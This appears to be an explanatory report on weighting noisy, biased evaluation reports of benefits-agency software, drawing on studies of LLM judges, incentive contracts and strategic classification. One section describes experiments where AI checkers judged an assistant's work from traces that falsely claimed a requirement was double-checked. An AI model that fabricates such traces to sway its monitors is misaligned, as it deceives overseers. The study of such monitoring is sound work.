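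Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who received the system's recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. Their threshold (c) was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the version, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those working alone. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. The tasks were short word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to benefit claims.

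### AI checkers and procedural traces

An agency might use one AI system to check another's decisions. The checker often receives a procedural trace, a written account of the steps the first system reportedly took. A thorough-looking trace might make the checker too trusting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models in *Beyond Accuracy*. They call the models overseers, but in the benefits agency such a model would be an observer.

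The models judged 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Each task had a correct version and a faulty one that broke a single requirement, and the customer review that exposed the fault was always shown. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the text of the reviews fixed, but varied the trace and whether each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. The trace ranged from none to an eight-step account in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement at issue, a claim that was false in the faulty version. Three runs of each combination produced 4,551 usable judgements.

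The models let through only 0.7% of the faulty recommendations when there was no trace, and none with the two most detailed traces. But three of the models rejected more of the correct recommendations as the trace became more detailed.

| False-alarm rate | No labels, no trace | No labels, fullest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, fullest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
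| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |

The other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed much less. Their false-alarm rates without labels rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant.

Labels removed one cause of the false alarms, which was uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Without labels, the models gave this reason for about 60% of their false alarms, and with labels they never gave it. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the models rejected a recommendation because no review positively confirmed one of the requirements. These rejections became more common in Qwen and MiniMax with fuller traces, perhaps because a longer trace gives the checker more claims to confirm.

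Chen and colleagues conclude that traces shifted the models' threshold and left their ability intact. Across all five models without labels, d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7 while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The evidence for the shift is strong, but the d′ figures are less informative because, with no misses, d′ depends partly on the correction for perfect scores. A perfect record on twice as many tasks would have raised it from 2.7 to 2.9. A test this easy could not have detected a modest change in ability. It also does not show whether a trace can hide an error when the evidence against it is buried or missing, as it often will be in a benefits file.

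The official's test of a checker has to include proper refusals as well as wrongful ones. If she tried Qwen only on refusals she knew to be wrongful, it might look almost perfect. She also can't rely on the model's stated confidence to filter out its false alarms. Qwen's confidence averaged 95 out of 100 when it rightly accepted a recommendation and 94 when it wrongly rejected one, although Gemma's averages were further apart, at 91 and 76.

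Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed trace prevents seven misses and adds 105 false alarms across 1,000 unlabelled recommendations, half of them faulty. The trace is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

### When the reference method is also wrong

The reviewers can also make mistakes, in which case the comparison measures disagreement between two imperfect methods. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake.

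Suppose the reviewers' scores are 0.2 too high on average. The unit scored 0.6 higher than the reviewers, so its true bias is 0.8. The reference sample cannot reveal this, because it shows only the unit's bias minus the reviewers' bias. But the reviewers' bias cancels when the official compares the unit's bias in group A with its bias in group B, provided the reviewers are equally biased for both groups and not, for example, more sceptical of claimants in group B. It also cancels when she compares two observers on the same cases, or one observer over time.

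Random mistakes by the reviewers do not shift the estimate of the unit's bias, but they make the unit look noisier than it is. The official can correct for this by having two reviewers examine some of the cases independently. Suppose the variance of the difference between the two reviewers is 0.4. If they are equally reliable, each reviewer's mistakes contribute 0.2. The difference between the unit and a single reviewer had a variance of 1.0, so subtracting one reviewer's 0.2 leaves 0.8 for the unit's noise.

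An observer's errors matter more when the judgements are yes-or-no. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, gives the example of a medical system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell when the system is wrong. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or no and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. In 100 cases, the doctors would dispute eight of the system's ten errors and 18 of its 90 correct answers. Treating the doctors' verdicts as the truth would therefore put the system's error rate at 26% rather than 10%.

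The official can still recover the true error rate if she knows how accurate the doctors are. They would dispute 20% of the answers if the system never erred and 80% if it always did, so each percentage point of real error adds 0.6 points to the disagreement. The 26% they dispute therefore implies an error rate of (26 − 20) / 0.6 = 10%. This method doesn't show which ten answers were wrong, and its result is sensitive to the assumption that the doctors are right 80% of the time. If they were really right 85% of the time, they would dispute 22% of the answers, and a calculation that still assumed 80% would give an error rate of about 3%. The official would have to test the doctors on cases with a known answer before using this method.

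An imperfect reference can also be useful when everyone uses the same one. Tempest-Walters cites early cholesterol tests, whose errors made it impossible to compare results across populations. The US CDC then established a common reference method across more than 500 laboratories, which made it possible to link cholesterol reliably to heart disease. Benefits offices that adopted the same re-examination method could compare their complaints units in the same way, even if the method was a little too strict everywhere.

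Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If a caseworker failed to file a claimant's payslips, and both the unit and the reviewers work from that file, they will agree on the wrong answer. The same can happen when one AI system judges another. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this circularity and reports, as early evidence, that a judge gave the same scores when he ran it twice. Repeating the run can show that the judge's scores contain little random error, but a biased judge would pass the same test. At the agency, the best protection is for the reviewers to go back to claimants and employers for evidence instead of relying on the file.

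## Discounting a report for its noise and bias

The reference sample gives the official an estimate of the complaints unit's bias and noise. She still has to work out how much the next return should change her opinion of the software. The method in this section assumes that the unit reports what it finds and doesn't adjust its scores in anticipation of her corrections.

### From a reported score to a best estimate

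For each criterion, she starts with the score she expected before reading the return, m. Three variances describe what she doesn't know:

- V is the variance of the true score around m.
- N is the variance of the noise in the report.
- B is the variance of the bias around the bias she expects, b.

She first subtracts b from the report. If she expects the unit's scores to be 0.6 too high, a report of −1 becomes −1.6. She then moves her estimate from m towards the corrected report by a fraction k of the distance between them. Her estimate would stay at m if k were 0 and would equal the corrected report if k were 1.

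Moving only part of the way means that she misses a share 1 − k of the real difference between the software and her expectation. But she also takes in a share k of the report's noise and unknown bias. If the true score, the noise and the bias are independent, her average squared error is

(1 − k)²V + k²(N + B)

A larger k shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − k)V + 2k(N + B), equals zero, so

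k = V / (V + N + B)

best estimate = m + k × (report − b − m)

working weight = value weight × k

Using the report this way reduces her average squared error from V to (1 − k)V. Among rules that move a fixed fraction of the way, this one has the smallest average squared error whatever the shape of the distributions. If the distributions are bell curves, no rule of any kind does better.

The official may be unable to estimate the variance of the bias but still be confident that the bias is no larger than some limit. To minimize her worst-case error, she uses the same formula with the square of that limit in place of B. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) applies this idea to how economists combine several imperfect measures of one thing, such as counts of cows, goats and televisions for a household's wealth.

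### The running example

Accuracy of flags has a noise variance of 0.25 and no bias, so k is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the working weight is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. For refusals avoided, k is 1 / (1 + 1 + 1), or one third, and the working weight is about 0.13.

The noise and unknown bias in the refusals report have a combined variance of 2, twice the variance of the true score. The official's average squared error would be 2 if she took the report at face value, 1 if she didn't read it, and 0.67 if she applied the discount. Whenever k is below one half, taking a report at face value produces a larger average squared error than not reading it.

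In the earlier calculation, the true scores were +1 and −1, and the software was worth 0.2. The unit reported +1 and 0, which came to 0.6 at her value weights. Her working weights lower this to 0.48, which is still far too high because a discount for unknown bias doesn't correct the one-point error in the second score. If a reference sample had shown that the unit scored refusals avoided one point too high, she would have subtracted the point and gotten about 0.28.

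### More reports or a measured bias

Averaging n reports from the same observer shrinks only the noise, so k becomes V / (V + N/n + B). The table compares averaging with measuring the bias on 100 reference cases, which reduces B to 0.01.

| Evidence | Working weight, accuracy | Working weight, refusals avoided | Uncertainty left about refusals avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% |
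| Ten reports | 0.59 | 0.19 | 52% |
| One report, bias measured | 0.48 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Ten reports, bias measured | 0.59 | 0.36 | 10% |

The weight on refusals avoided can't rise above 0.20 while the bias remains unknown, however many returns the official averages. With one reference sample, she can reach about the same weight from a single return. Collecting ten quarterly returns would take two and a half years, and averaging them works only if the software stays the same throughout. Averaging alone or a reference sample alone leaves about half of her uncertainty, because the noise and the bias contribute equally to the error. Using both removes nine tenths of her uncertainty.

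AI judges show the same pattern. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most generous model averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet all the models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Re-marking an essay made a model's score more stable but did not correct its harshness. Adjusting each model by its average error on ten human-marked essays cut the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays cut it to 160. Sunkavalli had not registered this part of the study in advance, and the human marks came from tutoring websites that do not identify the markers.

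Sunkavalli also split the variance of the marks by source, so the formula for k can be applied to real figures. Differences between essays contributed 14,552, differences in the models' overall harshness 4,048, models' different reactions to particular essays or topics 3,716, and random variation between runs 1,877. If the differences between essays count as the true variance, k is 0.60 for a single mark. Unlimited re-marking would raise it to 0.65, while knowing the model's harshness would raise it to 0.72 without any re-marking. Neither step removes the variance from models' reactions to particular essays. These values of k overstate how reliable the marks are, because an error that all 12 models share counts as a real difference between essays.

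Subtracting one number also works only if the bias is the same for good work and bad. On two of four sets of English essays, every model was harsher on the better essays, while on another set the models were usually harsher on the worse ones. The official can look for this in her reference sample, but random mistakes by her reviewers could create a false pattern. If a reviewer scores a case too low by chance, the case is grouped with the bad ones and the unit looks too generous on it. Sunkavalli avoided this by grouping the essays by one human marker's scores and measuring the models' errors against a second marker's scores.

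Other observers can also help average out bias if their errors are independent. But the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) made such similar errors that they were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Why the discount does not transfer

The value of k depends on V as well as on the observer's errors. Suppose the official uses the complaints unit to compare products that differ widely, so that V is 4 instead of 1. Then k for refusals avoided is 4 / 6, or 0.67. If she uses it to compare two nearly identical updates, with V at 0.25, k falls to 0.11, because the unit's errors are the same size but the differences it has to detect are smaller.

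Researchers who evaluate AI judges sometimes overlook this. A reliability coefficient measures what share of the variation in scores is real, much as k does, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found a published comparison that treated such a coefficient as a measure of the judge's ability, even though it depended partly on the samples being scored. The paper argues that to learn about the judge itself, researchers need to compare its judgments with correct answers or vary the wording of its instructions. A vendor who quotes a reliability of 0.9 from a trial elsewhere has therefore not given the official the k she needs.

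She also needs a separate k for each criterion. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), AI judges scoring answers from one dataset had a reliability of 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity, but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence.

### When one impression colours every score

So far the errors on the two criteria have been unrelated. Now suppose the manager of the complaints unit scores both. If he thinks well of the software, he may score both too high. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that comes from Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on how a rater's general impression of a person influences judgements of separate qualities.

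Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured how rating several criteria together affects the scores of paid online workers in Japan. The workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one version they rated a single criterion per task, and in the other they rated all five at once. Rating them together reduced the variance of a worker's scores across the criteria from 0.538 to 0.338 for the reviews, and from 0.558 to 0.404 for the profiles. The average scores hardly changed, so a check of averages would not have revealed the effect. Some of the drop may have occurred because the workers rated the separate criteria on different days, and day-to-day inconsistency would have spread those scores out.

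To handle related errors, the official replaces each variance with a matrix, a square table that has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances between criteria elsewhere. Let T, N and B now be the matrices for the true scores, the noise and the unknown bias, and let v be the column of value weights. The column of working weights, w, is

w = (T + N + B)⁻¹ T v

In words, she multiplies the value weights by the matrix for the true scores, then by the inverse of the matrix for the reported scores. If all the covariances are zero, this gives the same weights as before.

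Suppose the manager's general impression has a variance of 0.2 and affects both scores equally, while the total error on each criterion stays the same. The errors then have a covariance of 0.2, and the working weights fall from 0.48 to 0.46 and from 0.13 to 0.10. Each good score is now partly a sign that the manager was impressed, which makes the other good score less informative. When the official estimates accuracy alone, an extra point on refusals avoided now lowers her estimate by about 0.05.

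But scores on two criteria can also rise together because good software tends to be good at both. If the true scores have a covariance of 0.2 and the errors are unrelated, the reports have exactly the same variances and covariance as in the halo case, but the correct weights are 0.52 and 0.14. To tell the two cases apart, the official has to use the reference sample, where the differences between the manager's scores and the reviewers' scores contain only errors. Different reviewers should score the two criteria, because a reviewer who scored both might also have a halo effect.

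Ito and Kashima built the general impression into a statistical model. In the model, a worker's impression of a text depends on the text's quality and the worker's leniency, and every score the worker gives starts from that impression. The full model also assumes that a worker's scores vary equally on every criterion. They tested whether five to ten workers who rated everything at once could reproduce the average of 100 separate ratings. For the overall quality of the reviews, the full model did better than one without the impression at every panel size, with a correlation of 0.60 against 0.31 for ten workers. It also did better at five of the six panel sizes for the profiles. The results on individual criteria were erratic. With seven workers, the full model's correlation for the coherence of the reviews was 0.37, against 0.54 for the simpler model. The official wants to know about refusals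 in particular, so a correction of this kind may not help her.

Collecting the scores separately is simpler. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each criterion in a separate request, a measure of the halo effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell in five of the six models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one request per criterion in its main tests for the same reason. Separate requests cost more as the number of criteria grows, but a judge that scores all the criteria together also has more opportunities to let one score affect another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, adds that a weighted sum can give false credit when one criterion depends on another. For example, a quick reply to a complaint should earn no credit for speed if it went to the wrong claimant.

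With strong correlations, the matrix formula can give a criterion a negative working weight, so that a better score lowers the total. This can be correct if the official knows the covariances exactly, but her estimates from 100 cases will be rough. Lau illustrates the risk with a study of cash transfers and social distancing in Ghana, where a different weighting method gave negative weights to two of the six measures. The combined effect was positive and significant at the 1% level, although none of the six individual effects was, partly because the measure with the largest negative effect had the most negative weight. Lau's own method doesn't allow weights below zero, which is a sensible limit for the official too.

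### How mistakes in the weights show up

In the running example, the software's true worth has a variance of 0.52, so the official's average squared error is 0.52 if she reads nothing. If she reads one return and uses the correct working weights, the error falls to 0.18. If she uses her value weights as working weights instead, the error is 0.41, so she loses most of the benefit of the return.

Her estimates will then be too extreme. When reviewers examine software that looks excellent or terrible in the returns, they will find it closer to average. The problem gets worse when she picks the highest score from several candidates, because part of that score is probably due to error. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes how this happened in finance. Investors who used a mathematical method to choose the best mix of assets did worse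 than those who held equal amounts of each. The method favoured the assets with the highest estimated returns, which were also the ones with the largest errors in their estimates.

She can also correct the same bias twice. If the unit already subtracts 0.6 from its scores and she subtracts another 0.6, her estimates will be too low by a constant amount. Every update to an AI judge creates this risk. In Sunkavalli's study, Amazon's Nova Lite marked essays 148 points too low on average, and its successor only 23 points too low. Someone who kept adding 148 points after the update would have made the marks 125 points too high on average. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

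A less obvious form of double correction is to subtract the measured bias but leave B at its old value of 1.0. The working weight on refusals avoided then stays at 0.13 when it should be 0.20. The official's estimates will be too close to her starting expectation, and the reviewers' findings will tend to lie further from it than her estimates did.

Finally, she might drop the refusals avoided criterion because the reports on it are so poor. If she keeps the weight on accuracy at 0.48, her average squared error is 0.23, which is better than using the value weights but worse than using the discounted report. If she instead lets accuracy count for the whole score, the error is 0.57, which is worse than if she had read no reports. Dropping the criterion also means her total can miss harm to claimants. If the true score for refusals avoided fell by three points, the software's worth would fall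 by 1.2. Her total with the working weights would fall by only 0.4 on average, but without the criterion it would not change at all.

Lau discusses a similar choice in a study of small businesses in Mexico, which measured owners' confidence and goal-setting with eight survey questions. The researchers made a second index that left out two of the questions, because consulting advice might not have affected those answers directly. Lau suggests keeping such measures but assuming that they are more biased than the others, which gives them less weight.

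### Whether a badly observed harm counts for less

Claimants who are ill, poor or unsure of their rights may be the least likely to complain, so the reports about them will often be the least reliable. The official then reduces the weight on those reports from 0.40 to 0.13. The agency's failure to listen to these claimants seems to have become a reason to care less about them.

This objection is partly mistaken, because the discount applies to the report and not to the harm. The official still multiplies her best estimate of refusals avoided by 0.4. The discount only limits how far one report can move that estimate, whether the news is good or bad. Suppose that earlier audits lead her to expect a score of −1 and the unit reports 0, perhaps because few people complained. If she took the report at face value, she would count no harm from wrongful refusals against the software. With the discount,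 her estimate moves only to −0.67, so wrongful refusals still lower the software's worth by 0.27.

She should record the value weight and the discount in separate columns. Laufer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a mathematical model alone whether its designer left out a value by accident or on purpose. A single figure of 0.13 would create the same doubt, because it could mean either that the reports are poor or that the agency doesn't much mind wrongly refusing people.

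The objection is stronger when the agency observes some people less well than others. Suppose the true score for refusals avoided is −1 for group A and −2 for group B, and the official expects 0 for both. Her reports have an error variance of 0.25 for group A and 2 for group B. On average, she will estimate −0.8 for group A and −0.67 for group B, so group B looks better off even though it is treated worse. The formula has worked as intended, because it minimises the average error over all the scores that a group might have had, but this does not help a group whose score is −2.

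Better measurement is the right response. If the official measured the bias for group B and averaged ten reports, her estimate would be about −1.8 on average. She can also use the calculation to decide where to spend the money. The estimate of refusals avoided is the place to start, because it accounts for 60% of the uncertainty that remains about the software's worth after one return. Where she can't afford ten reports, she can at least use a reference sample to set a separate starting expectation for each group, instead of assuming zero for both.

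Discounting every score by the same factor would not help if the bias differs between groups. Laufer and colleagues cite an algorithm that helped to distribute health services to 200 million Americans a year. It predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. Because Black patients had had less access to care, their predicted costs understated their needs, and the algorithm recommended too few of them for help. Multiplying every score by one third would not have changed how the patients ranked.

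More measurement doesn't settle the matter if the official has decided that refusals avoided needs a minimum score and that no gain in accuracy can make up for falling below it. Laufer and colleagues note that decision-makers who are maximising something else tend to do the least that a minimum standard allows. For example, a developer who must include some rent-controlled flats in a new building will usually include exactly the required number. The official should therefore keep the value weight of 0.4 alongside the minimum, so that improvements above the minimum still count.

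She also has to be careful about applying the minimum to her discounted estimate. Suppose the minimum true score for refusals avoided is −1. If the scores follow bell curves, 16% of the software she might face would fall below it. But her discounted estimate reaches −1 only when the unit reports −3 or worse, which happens about 4% of the time, so she would let most failing software through.

Instead, she can fail the software if the chance that its true score is below −1 exceeds a limit, say 10%. If one return gives a score of −0.5, her estimate is −0.17, but the chance that the true score is below −1 is 15%, so the software fails. If ten reports average −0.5 after she has measured and subtracted the bias, her estimate is lower, at −0.45, but that chance is only 4%, so the software passes. Under this rule, poor evidence about refusals counts against the software, so an agency that wants to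 keep using it has a reason to find out how many claims the software wrongly refuses.

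## Choosing weights when the developer responds to them

The weights in the vendor's contract need a separate calculation, because the vendor will use them to decide where to put its engineers.

### Effort moves to what is measured and paid for

Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills covered by the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. Both effects can occur, because paying for one task encourages more work and draws attention away from other tasks.

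The redirection can be so harmful that it is best not to pay for results at all. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he takes care. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed price, working fast tires him as much per hour as working carefully, and a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner. Any bonus for finishing on time makes him spend all his hours on speed, so a fixed price is better. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

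Holmstrom and Milgrom cite business patterns that fit the model. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no performance pay. Neither pattern comes from an experiment, so other explanations remain possible.

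The model also suggests remedies other than new weights. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's time, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The benefits agency could pay the vendor for accurate flags and pay a separate team a fixed fee to find and correct wrongful refusals.

### The best weight for one criterion

Haupt and colleagues adapted this model to AI benchmarks, where a designer publishes weights for the test questions and a laboratory decides what to improve. The same calculation applies to the official and the vendor, and it has five steps when there is a single criterion.

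1. The vendor decides how far to raise the true score. Raising it by q points costs q² / 2x, where x is the criterion's improvability. A larger x means cheaper improvement.
2. The agency pays a fixed fee plus v for every point of the reported score. If the errors in the report have a variance of s, the payment has a variance of v²s. A vendor with risk aversion r regards this as a cost of ½rv²s.
3. The vendor's gain from the variable payment is vq − q² / 2x − ½rv²s, which is largest when q = xv. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the improvement.
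4. Each point is worth w to the official, where w is her value weight. The vendor will sign only if the fee covers its work and its risk, so she has to count both costs. The total gain is wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv².
5. The total is largest where its derivative, wx − xv − rsv, equals zero.

The best weight to publish is therefore

v* = w × x / (x + rs)

If the reports have no errors or the vendor doesn't mind risk, rs is zero and the official should publish her value weight. Otherwise she should publish a lower weight, because a higher one also makes the vendor's pay vary more by chance, and the vendor will charge for that risk.

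In the running example, let improvability and risk aversion both be 1. The reports on accuracy have an error variance of 0.25, so the contract weight on accuracy is 0.6 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.48. The weight on refusals avoided depends on what the vendor knows about the complaints unit's bias.

| | Accuracy of flags | Refusals avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Value weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Contract weight if the vendor knows the bias | 0.48 | 0.20 |
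| Contract weight if it does not | 0.48 | 0.13 |

A constant bias that the vendor knows doesn't change its incentives. If the unit always scores refusals avoided 0.6 points too high, a weight of 0.20 adds 0.12 to every payment whatever the vendor does, and the two sides can lower the fixed fee by 0.12 to offset it. The only remaining risk is the noise, which has a variance of 1, so the weight is 0.4 × 1 / 2 = 0.20. If the vendor doesn't know the bias, that uncertainty adds another 1 to the variance, and the weight falls to 0.4 × 1 / 3, or about 0.13.

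An official who has measured the bias on a reference sample should therefore tell the vendor, or subtract the bias in the payment formula. Keeping the figure to herself would improve her reading of the returns but leave the vendor with the risk. Paying at the full value weights would be a worse mistake. With the bias unknown, the total gain would be 0.055 instead of 0.17, because most of the benefit would be spent compensating the vendor for risk.

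These contract weights equal the working weights from the previous section only because of the numbers in the example. The discount for reading a report depends on the variance of the true score, while the contract formula uses improvability instead. If the vendor could improve on refusals four times as easily, the contract weight with an unknown bias would rise from 0.13 to 0.27, but the weight for reading the returns would stay at 0.13.

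### Several criteria at once

Work on one criterion often affects another. A vendor that makes its software quicker to flag suspicious claims may catch more improper ones but also cause more wrongful refusals. To allow for this, Haupt and colleagues replace the single numbers with columns and tables:

- w is the column of value weights, and v is the column of published weights.
- a is the column of efforts that the vendor puts into its various activities.
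- A shows how much one unit of each activity raises each true score.
- C describes the cost of the activities, so that the total cost is ½aᵀCa. The raised T means that a column has been turned into a row, or a table's rows into columns.
- Σ holds the variances and covariances of the errors in the reported scores.
- r is the vendor's risk aversion, as before.

The vendor's best choice of effort is C⁻¹Aᵀv. This raises the true scores by AC⁻¹Aᵀv, so the table M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ plays the part of improvability. Each entry in M shows how much a unit of weight on one criterion changes the true score on another, or on the same one. The total gain is now

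wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½rvᵀΣv

Setting its derivative to zero gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, and so

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

When each activity affects only one score, this is the rule Holmstrom and Milgrom derived for pay, in different notation. If M and Σ are diagonal, it reduces to the one-criterion formula for each criterion.

In the table below, the two criteria now conflict, so that each unit of weight on one lowers the true score on the other by half a point. The reports on accuracy are the same in every row, but the best weight on accuracy changes with the quality of the reports on refusals.

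| Reports on refusals avoided | Weight on accuracy | Weight on refusals avoided | Change in true score for refusals avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.45 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
| As in the example, bias unknown | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| None | 0.32 | 0 | −0.16 |

When the official can't reward the vendor for avoiding wrongful refusals, she protects claimants by paying less for accuracy. If she set the weight on accuracy using only the accuracy reports, she would give the vendor too strong an incentive for accuracy.

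The weights in the middle row produce the largest total gain, but they leave claimants slightly worse off than if the vendor had done nothing. If the official has set a minimum score for refusals avoided, she has to enforce it separately, because the formula's total still rises when that score falls, as long as accuracy gains more.

### A bias that the developer can influence

In these calculations, the complaints unit's bias is fixed before the vendor starts work, but the vendor may be able to change it. For example, the vendor could leave the complaints phone number out of refusal letters, so that fewer people complain and the unit reports fewer wrongful refusals.

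When the vendor knows the unit's original bias, the best contract weight on refusals avoided is 0.20. If a false point costs the vendor as much to produce as a real one, the vendor will produce equal amounts of both. The cost of manipulation then adds 1 to the denominator, and the best weight falls to 0.4 × 1 / 3, or 0.13. This is the same weight as for a fixed bias that the vendor doesn't know. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out in a footnote that, more generally, the best incentives under a suitable cost of manipulation are the same as under random error.

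The official is still worse off than with the fixed bias, because she could remove the risk from that bias by measuring it once and telling the vendor. Here the contract itself creates the bias, so a reference sample drawn before the contract can't measure it, and a higher weight makes it larger. At the best weight, half of the reported improvement is false.

The manipulation may also hurt claimants directly, since people who can't complain don't get their refusals reversed. The best weight falls to 0.07 if every false point lowers the true score by half a point, and to zero if the loss is a full point, because the harm then cancels the vendor's real improvements. The official would do better to take control of the refusal letters away from the vendor.

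### An audit of benchmark questions

To use the formula, someone has to estimate welfare, improvability and variance. Haupt and colleagues looked for rough measures of all three for OLMES, a collection of standard test questions for language models.

The measure of welfare came from a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they would like AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model matched each test question to the work activities it drew on most. Under the ranking by desire for automation, only 6% of the weighted matches fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27% and 29% fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. In a set of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions was inferior to at least one general-knowledge question when both kinds of preference were considered.

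To study improvability, the researchers compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training. For half of the questions, fine-tuning on example answers improved performance with the fewest resources. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) did so for 35%, and more of the initial training on general text did so for 14%. Questions in this last group typically took 29 times as many resources to improve on as those in the fine-tuning group.

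The variance estimates came from a smaller model that its makers had trained eight times with different random starting points. After adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best continuation of a passage, had about three times as much unexplained variation as the exam-style test MMLU. A laboratory that improves its model's real ability can therefore be less sure that the improvement will show in its HellaSwag score than in its MMLU score.

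Haupt and colleagues suggest that equal weights steer laboratories towards the questions that are easiest to improve, and that weights that account for incentives would reduce this distortion. The formula alone doesn't support the second claim. If two questions matter equally and their scores are equally noisy, it gives the easier one at least as much weight. It would shift effort towards harder questions only if they mattered more or had more reliable scores.

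The three measures are limited. Workers' preferences leave out consumers, scientists and risks to public safety. The estimates of cost and noise come from two different families of small models, and the noise estimates exclude 36% of the questions. The researchers also didn't combine the measures into a final set of weights. The audit can be used to identify questions that look weak on all three, but not to determine how much any question should count.

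### When the people being judged respond

Claimants also react to the software. If careful paperwork makes little difference to whether the agency pays, fewer people will prepare it carefully. A series of theoretical papers by the political scientists Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty examines rules that change the behaviour they are supposed to classify.

In the basic model of Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, at a cost that varies between people. The system then sees a noisy signal and either rewards or punishes the person. In terms of the benefits agency, a claimant files a proper claim if

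cost of doing so ≤ stakes × (chance that a proper claim is paid − chance that an improper claim is paid)

The stakes are the difference between what the claimant gets if the agency pays and what the claimant gets if it refuses. The rule's designer knows how people will respond and announces the rule in advance.

Penn and Patty prove that the best rule has a single cut-off, but that the most accurate rule sometimes rewards people below it, even though higher signals suggest compliance. In their example, 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The most accurate ordinary rule, which rewards people above the cut-off, raises compliance to 91% and classifies 85% of people correctly. The most accurate reversed rule cuts compliance to 7% but classifies 87% correctly, because when almost nobody complies, punishing nearly everyone is usually right. Penn's earlier paper, *Optimal classification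 with endogenous behavior* (2025), contains a similar case, in which the reversed rule classifies 80.1% of people correctly, compared with 78.7% for the ordinary rule.

A developer can raise a system's accuracy by making people's behaviour easier to predict, even if the behaviour gets worse. The examples show this fault in accuracy as a target, although no benefits agency would openly pay the most suspicious claims and refuse the rest. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, also warn that an accuracy-maximising system may encourage compliance in one group and discourage it in another. They propose a fairness test called "aligned incentives", which a system passes if it gives people in different groups similar reasons to comply.

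### Weighting right and wrong decisions

Whether a developer can gain by discouraging proper claims depends on how the official scores the four possible outcomes. Penn and Patty give conditions that prevent such a gain. Among paid claims, a proper claim must score at least as high as an improper one, and the same must hold among refused claims. The scoring must also not favour mistakes on both proper and improper claims.

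| Outcome | Plain accuracy | Alternative scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Proper claim paid | 1 | 1 |
| Proper claim refused | 0 | 0 |
| Improper claim refused | 1 | 0 |
| Improper claim paid | 0 | −1 |

Plain accuracy breaks the condition for refused claims, because refusing an improper claim earns a point and refusing a proper one earns nothing. The condition removes the developer's interest in having more improper claims to catch. A wrongful refusal still loses the point that the agency would have earned by paying the claim, even though the condition seems to treat it as no worse than a correct refusal.

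The alternative scoring meets all the conditions. It equals plain accuracy minus one point for every improper claim, so the two scorings would rank every rule in the same order if claimants' behaviour never changed, but they differ once behaviour responds. In the example from Penn and Patty, the ordinary rule earns about 77 points per 100 people under the alternative scoring, and the reversed rule loses about 6.

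If the official wants wrongful refusals to count for more, she should raise the credit for paying a proper claim from 1 to 2. Scoring a wrongful refusal at −1 would create the same gap between paying and refusing a proper claim, but would break the condition for refused claims again. Breaking a condition doesn't always produce a reversed rule, and Penn and Patty show only that it will in some circumstances. Their results also assume that the designer knows how costly compliance is across the population and that people understand the rule, which is doubtful for a complicated benefit.

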